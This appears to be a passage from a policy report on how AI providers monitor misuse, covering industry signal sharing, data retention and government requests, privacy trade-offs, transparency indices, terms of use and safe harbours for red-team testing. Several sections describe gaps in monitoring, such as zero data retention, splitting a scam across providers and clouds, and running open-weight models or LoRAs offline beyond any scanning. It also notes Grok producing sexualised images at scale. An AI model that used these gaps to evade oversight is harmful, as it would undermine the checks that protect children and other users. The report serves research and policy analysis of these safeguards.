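An offender may use a chatbot to write messages to a child, a social network to send them and a payment app to collect money. If the AI company bans him, the other two companies may never find out. Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, lets companies warn one another about child sexual exploitation. A company that finds abuse can share a signal, such as an account, a web address or a pattern of behaviour. Other members then investigate whether it relates to anything on their own services and decide what to do.

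The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* counts 31 participating companies, three of them financial institutions. They shared nearly a million signals in 2025, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. One signal can lead to several actions or confirm something a company already suspected, so dividing these roughly 77,000 items by the number of signals doesn't give the share of signals that were useful.

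Sharing more signals hasn't clearly led to more enforcement. Lantern's members have shared more than two million signals since its launch, nearly half of them in 2025, and have taken more than 350,000 enforcement actions. If the Tech Coalition counted actions the same way throughout, less than a quarter of those actions came in 2025. The headline figures also don't show how many signals came from AI companies or concerned AI-generated material.

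Sharing signals can also spread mistakes. The father wrongly flagged for a photo of his daughter's rash might lose his social media and payment accounts along with access to his chatbot. Lantern's rule that each company assesses a signal for itself is an important protection, but only if the company has enough evidence to disagree.

Companies can also share tools without passing on accusations about particular people. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* (2025) describes a classifier that detects grooming in Korean, a language in which a small company might struggle to collect enough examples on its own. OpenAI has published abuse patterns it has seen so that other companies can look for them.

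### Whether the fixes reduce harm

The best evidence is about detection. In the 2022 comparison, OpenAI's researchers changed how they chose new examples but kept the starting data and the number of labels about the same, so active learning very probably caused the extra improvement. Showing that people later received less harmful output is much harder.

Providers often publish before-and-after results in announcements or in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations about mental health. That is a large improvement if the measurements are sound, but OpenAI had worked with more than 170 clinicians on the problem, so the result can't show how much user reports contributed. Their effect is also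 hard to isolate because a new model usually differs from the old one in many other ways.

Before-and-after scores can also overstate the improvement users experience. If the test prompts resemble the examples added to training, the model may have learned those cases without getting better at new ones. A useful comparison also needs harmless requests, which the CCDH's test of help with attacks lacked. Some people whose requests a provider blocks will switch to an open-weight model, which lowers the harm the provider measures but not necessarily the total harm.

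Outsiders have limited public information for checking what providers do. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 organisations publicly documented the effects of their models. It found uneven progress, while companies were increasingly sharing such information privately.

None of the studies described here isolates the effect of user reports, but a provider could measure it fairly easily. It could train two copies of a classifier on the same data, adding confirmed user reports to one and an equal number of examples from automated flags to the other. It could then run both on the following month's traffic and have reviewers check what was flagged, without knowing which copy had flagged it, along with a random sample that neither had flagged. If the copy trained on reports found more of the violations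 that automated systems usually miss, the provider would have a good reason to make reporting easier and to tell people what their reports had changed.

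## What monitoring reads, what it misses and what outsiders can check

To compare two classifiers on a month of traffic, a provider would have to store private conversations and let reviewers read some of them. Providers already do both to enforce their policies. How much they store and read depends on the product and the contract, and outsiders can check very little of this activity.

### What providers keep and who may read it

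Automated checks cover most of what consumers send to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even when users turn off chat history or training. In 2025, for example, OpenAI kept "temporary" chats for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Pandit and colleagues found that all six consumer services they studied mentioned automated filtering in their terms, but none explained the methods.

People read far fewer chats than software does. OpenAI's 2025 rules let authorised staff and contractors view content to investigate abuse, among other reasons. Anthropic barred its employees from reading chats by default, with exceptions for feedback and for safety staff enforcing the usage policy. Google's reviewers, some of whom worked for outside firms, also read a sample of Gemini chats to improve the product. Google advised users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

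An employer may be able to read chats too, since OpenAI lets large business customers export their employees' conversations. All six services in Pandit's study shared users' inputs and outputs with third parties, but only the French company Mistral gave a detailed list of those third parties.

The companies published these retention periods for their consumer apps in 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
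|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to five years if the user allows training | 18 months unless the user changes the setting |
| Chats with history turned off | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 72 hours |
| Flagged or reviewed chats | No fixed limit where OpenAI needs them for safety or legal reasons | Up to two years, and classifier scores up to seven | Up to three years if a person reviewed them, even if the user deletes them |

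A court can override these periods. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's outputs, including chats that users had deleted. Those users could not opt out. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under the order ended in September.

### Government requests for user data

Police can also ask for stored conversations. OpenAI received 794 government requests from January to June 2026, about 11 times as many as in the second half of 2024.

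| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

A non-content request is for details such as a user's name, email address and payment history, and often comes as a subpoena. A content request, such as a search warrant, is for what the user typed, uploaded or received. Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI discloses data to governments only in response to valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

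Many requests don't lead to disclosure. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data for 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. The headline figures for 2026 count only requests, not how many led to disclosure. The increase could reflect more users, more crime involving ChatGPT, or more police officers who know they can request data.

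Anthropic gets far fewer requests. It reported none for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported 20 non-content requests and provided data for seven of them. It also reported two content requests and provided data for both. It received another seven requests to preserve data while an agency sought a legal order. The company tells affected users about requests unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

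These counts leave out some demands for data. American law lets companies report national security requests only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to more than three times the number of ordinary content requests. The counts also exclude requests from lawyers in civil lawsuits, which OpenAI handles through a separate procedure (OpenAI, 2026). A husband's lawyer in a divorce could try to get his wife's chats without adding to the government total.

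### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Sam Altman said in July 2025 that these conversations lack the legal confidentiality of talks with a doctor or lawyer, and that this should change. Scanning every conversation intrudes on all users' privacy to catch a small number of criminals. Users agree to the scanning, but in a contract that most of them never read.

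The intrusion is worse when violations are rare, because most flags can then be wrong. Many of the innocent people whose chats attract attention also have the most to lose, such as abuse survivors or mothers with frightening thoughts about their babies. A careful offender can avoid monitoring by downloading an open-weight model, and the loss of privacy then falls mainly on people who were never going to hurt anyone.

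Providers have a good answer to part of the privacy objection to monitoring. When software scores a message and discards it, no person sees it who might recognise the user or repeat what they wrote. A second automated check can greatly reduce how much people read. Human review can also protect users, because a reviewer who reads the whole conversation may allow a novelist's request that a filter would have blocked.

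Many offenders aren't careful, which also weakens the argument about careful offenders. The Tumbler Ridge shooter discussed violence on ChatGPT and opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first. Thousands of people upload abuse images to services that scan for such images.

These replies are a better argument for scanning than for long storage. Once a reviewer has dismissed a flag, the provider has little reason to keep the chat beyond the ordinary period, except to train its classifiers. Anthropic at least sets a maximum of two years. With an open-ended exception for "safety", people can't know how long their chats will be kept.

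### Where monitoring thins out

In 2025, OpenAI by default kept logs from its developer service for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, can't let another company store their files. Zero data retention solves that problem, but OpenAI requires customers to get approval for it.

Under zero data retention, filters can still block a request while the model is handling it. According to its 2025 documentation, OpenAI still scanned images for CSAM and kept suspected ones for review. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers, so it might know that an account had set off its weapons filter 300 times without being able to read the requests.

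The provider mainly loses the ability to review past activity, so it can't summarise a month of use to find a click farm or reread old conversations after a victim complains. Accepting that loss to protect patients' records is reasonable if the provider vets the customer first, but it would be much harder to justify for anonymous accounts.

Cloud companies that sell access to AI models do some of the monitoring themselves. Amazon runs automated abuse checks on its Bedrock service and says that the companies whose models it offers there can't see customers' prompts. Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud and lets some approved customers opt out of human review. If someone splits a scam between Anthropic's own service and two clouds, each company may see only a minor customer.

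Ordinary business contracts create a smaller gap. The developer may know who its users are, but the provider knows them only by a code, if at all.

The gap between rules and monitoring is widest with open-weight models, because the licence forbids misuse that the provider can't observe. Meta could in principle sue someone who used Llama to plan a crime, but it would have to find out without any logs to search. The licence mostly influences companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. A hosting site can delete a model's page, but not the copies already downloaded.

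### Abuse images and downloadable models

The best evidence on this gap concerns CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the British charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw.

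Much of the concern is about LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that adjust an existing model to produce images of a particular person or kind. They are cheap to make and easy to share. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models for making abuse material, some of which generated likenesses of known victims. Offenders can run such files offline, where no provider can scan the prompts or report the user.

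The share of the material that comes from open-weight models is harder to determine, because the headline totals aren't broken down by type of model and offenders can strip out the data that would identify the software. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* mentions the spread of open-source video models in 2025 when discussing the rise in videos, but it also warns that the total depends on where the charity's analysts look and what the public reports. The increase from 13 to 3,443 videos is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't mean that offenders made exactly 265 times as many.

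Reports from AI companies can't fill this gap, because a company reports only what it can see, and it can't monitor an open-weight model that people run themselves. Hosted models are also a danger, because a provider that can monitor requests may choose not to. Grok was a hosted service whose owner could have monitored every request, and it still produced sexualised images on a vast scale.

Some governments have therefore targeted the tools themselves, as Britain has with a new offence covering models optimised to produce CSAM. When the Internet Watch Foundation reviewed the law in early 2026, the United States had no federal offence aimed explicitly at such models, and the European Union was negotiating one. A ban on specialised models gives police something to look for on a seized computer without requiring anyone to monitor ordinary users. It does little to stop people from misusing general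 models they haven't modified.

### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can compare a usage policy with an archived copy, or send a chatbot test prompts and record which ones it refuses. But outsiders can't see silent flags or measure how many violations a provider misses.

CyberTipline totals are easier to check than most enforcement figures because NCMEC receives the reports and publishes its own annual count for each company. Nobody outside Anthropic independently counts its bans, so readers of its transparency page could not detect even large errors in how it classified accounts.

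The EU's Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish standard data tables, which its *Transparency Report 2025* accompanies. ChatGPT's classification as a very large search engine should lead to more disclosure, because the Act subjects such services to annual independent audits and lets vetted researchers request data on systemic risks. These duties start four months after OpenAI receives formal notice, so they should apply from around the end of 2026. However, the classification is based on ChatGPT's search feature, and OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover data about private chats that don't use search.

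### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The researchers contacted 23 companies, seven of which submitted reports about themselves, and compiled reports on six others from public information. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond.

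Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several others stricter. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that houses the Index, has partnerships with IBM and Google, although the researchers say these didn't affect the scores.

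Five indicators concern usage policies. All 13 companies met the two basic ones, which cover who may use the model and for what. The other three measure whether a company discloses its enforcement methods, enforcement statistics, and differences between regions. The paper's category scores show how many of these three each company met.

| Indicators met, out of three | Companies |
|---|---|
| 3 | Anthropic |
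| 2 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer |
| 1 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |
| 0 | Meta |

Anthropic therefore met both enforcement indicators and Meta met neither. Only one of the three indicators is about regions, so the five companies with two points must each have met at least one enforcement indicator. So between one and six companies disclosed both how and how often they enforce their policies.

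OpenAI's disclosures had become less detailed. Wan and colleagues note that its 2024 disclosure described classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans, while the document for its o3 model mentioned little more than that the model could refuse to generate an image. OpenAI has since published a much fuller account of its review process, so its next score may be higher.

A company can earn the point for statistics by publishing a total that counts spammers and would-be attackers together, and nobody checks whether the total is right. The 2025 edition also dropped earlier indicators on whether companies justify enforcement decisions and allow appeals. An explanation and a chance to appeal may matter more to a user who has just lost an account than the number of other users banned.

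### "Terms of (Ab)Use"

Pandit and colleagues asked what a consumer in the European Union could learn from the contract alone. They studied ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat, using copies of the terms from 6 November 2025. Four annotators worked in different pairs, with two people answering the same questions about each service. One annotator settled disagreements.

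All six contracts made users responsible for following the rules and liable for what the model produced, particularly if a third party complained. The providers accepted no such liability. Someone who asks for a summary and gets a defamatory one could therefore be responsible for it, even though the model wrote it.

The providers also kept wide discretion over penalties. Pandit and colleagues found no contract with clear criteria for which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. Anthropic's contract also allowed it to "degrade" the service but did not define the term. Four of the six providers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) offered human involvement in decisions to suspend or terminate an account.

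The paper argues that such terms may be unfair under EU law, which protects consumers against contracts that depart from good faith and create a significant imbalance to their detriment. The argument about liability is persuasive when an ordinary request produces a harmful answer, but weaker when someone works hard to get round a safeguard, since that person has contributed a great deal to the result. The claim that the terms may be unfair is a call for regulators to investigate, not a court ruling.

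The researchers looked only at documents that formed part of the contract, so they excluded help pages that might explain enforcement better. That was sensible for a study of users' rights, because a company can rewrite a help page without changing the contract. Several providers have also updated their terms since the study.

Mistral's terms prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to. The paper notes that the terms didn't distinguish individual consumers from businesses. A consumer who took the clause literally might not report a dangerous failure that a regulator would want to know about.

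### Why safety testing can break the rules

To test whether a filter stops threatening letters, an outsider has to ask for one, and that request looks the same to the provider as one from someone who wants to frighten a neighbour. All the services in Pandit's study except Google's explicitly banned jailbreaking and reverse engineering. OpenAI's current ban on "unsolicited safety testing" would also cover tests like the CCDH's.

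A lawsuit could ruin a researcher even if it failed, but suspension is the more realistic threat, and a researcher who loses an account may lose months of work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether its image generator reproduced frames from films. A large campaign group can buy new accounts and hire lawyers, but a graduate student may choose a safer topic instead.

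In 2024, Longpre and others proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and those who lost access could appeal to someone independent of the company. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

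Providers have reasonable concerns about exempting testers from their rules. If moderators had to leave every self-described tester alone, criminals could avoid enforcement by claiming to be researchers. Thousands of people may also use a published jailbreak before the company fixes it. Some tests, especially any that produced CSAM, would be illegal whatever the company promised.

These concerns count more against protecting researchers' accounts than against promising not to sue them. A legal promise can depend on what the researcher did, including whether they reported the flaw promptly and avoided other people's data. The company can still block dangerous answers in the meantime. Protecting accounts is harder because the provider often has to act before it knows who is asking. Vetting researchers in advance would help, as long as the company doesn't choose all of them itself, since it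 might prefer those unlikely to embarrass it. For researchers who haven't been vetted, a quick appeal is more realistic than immunity from suspension.

After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Its later ban on unsolicited testing may conflict with that protection, so a researcher would want written confirmation of which rule applies. Five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they give outside researchers free credits to use their models.

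The Index also has an indicator for safe harbours, but it covers only whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. A company could presumably meet it even if its policy were to sue them. IBM met every indicator in that category, so it must have disclosed its policy. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none, so they can't have disclosed theirs.

The broadest commitment is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, and not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules. Wan and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer as full signatories and xAI as a partial one, while Meta and DeepSeek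 had not signed.

The Code protects evaluators who receive access under its terms, and it mainly covers large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A student who wants to test whether a chatbot writes hateful essays in Persian would probably still need the company's permission.
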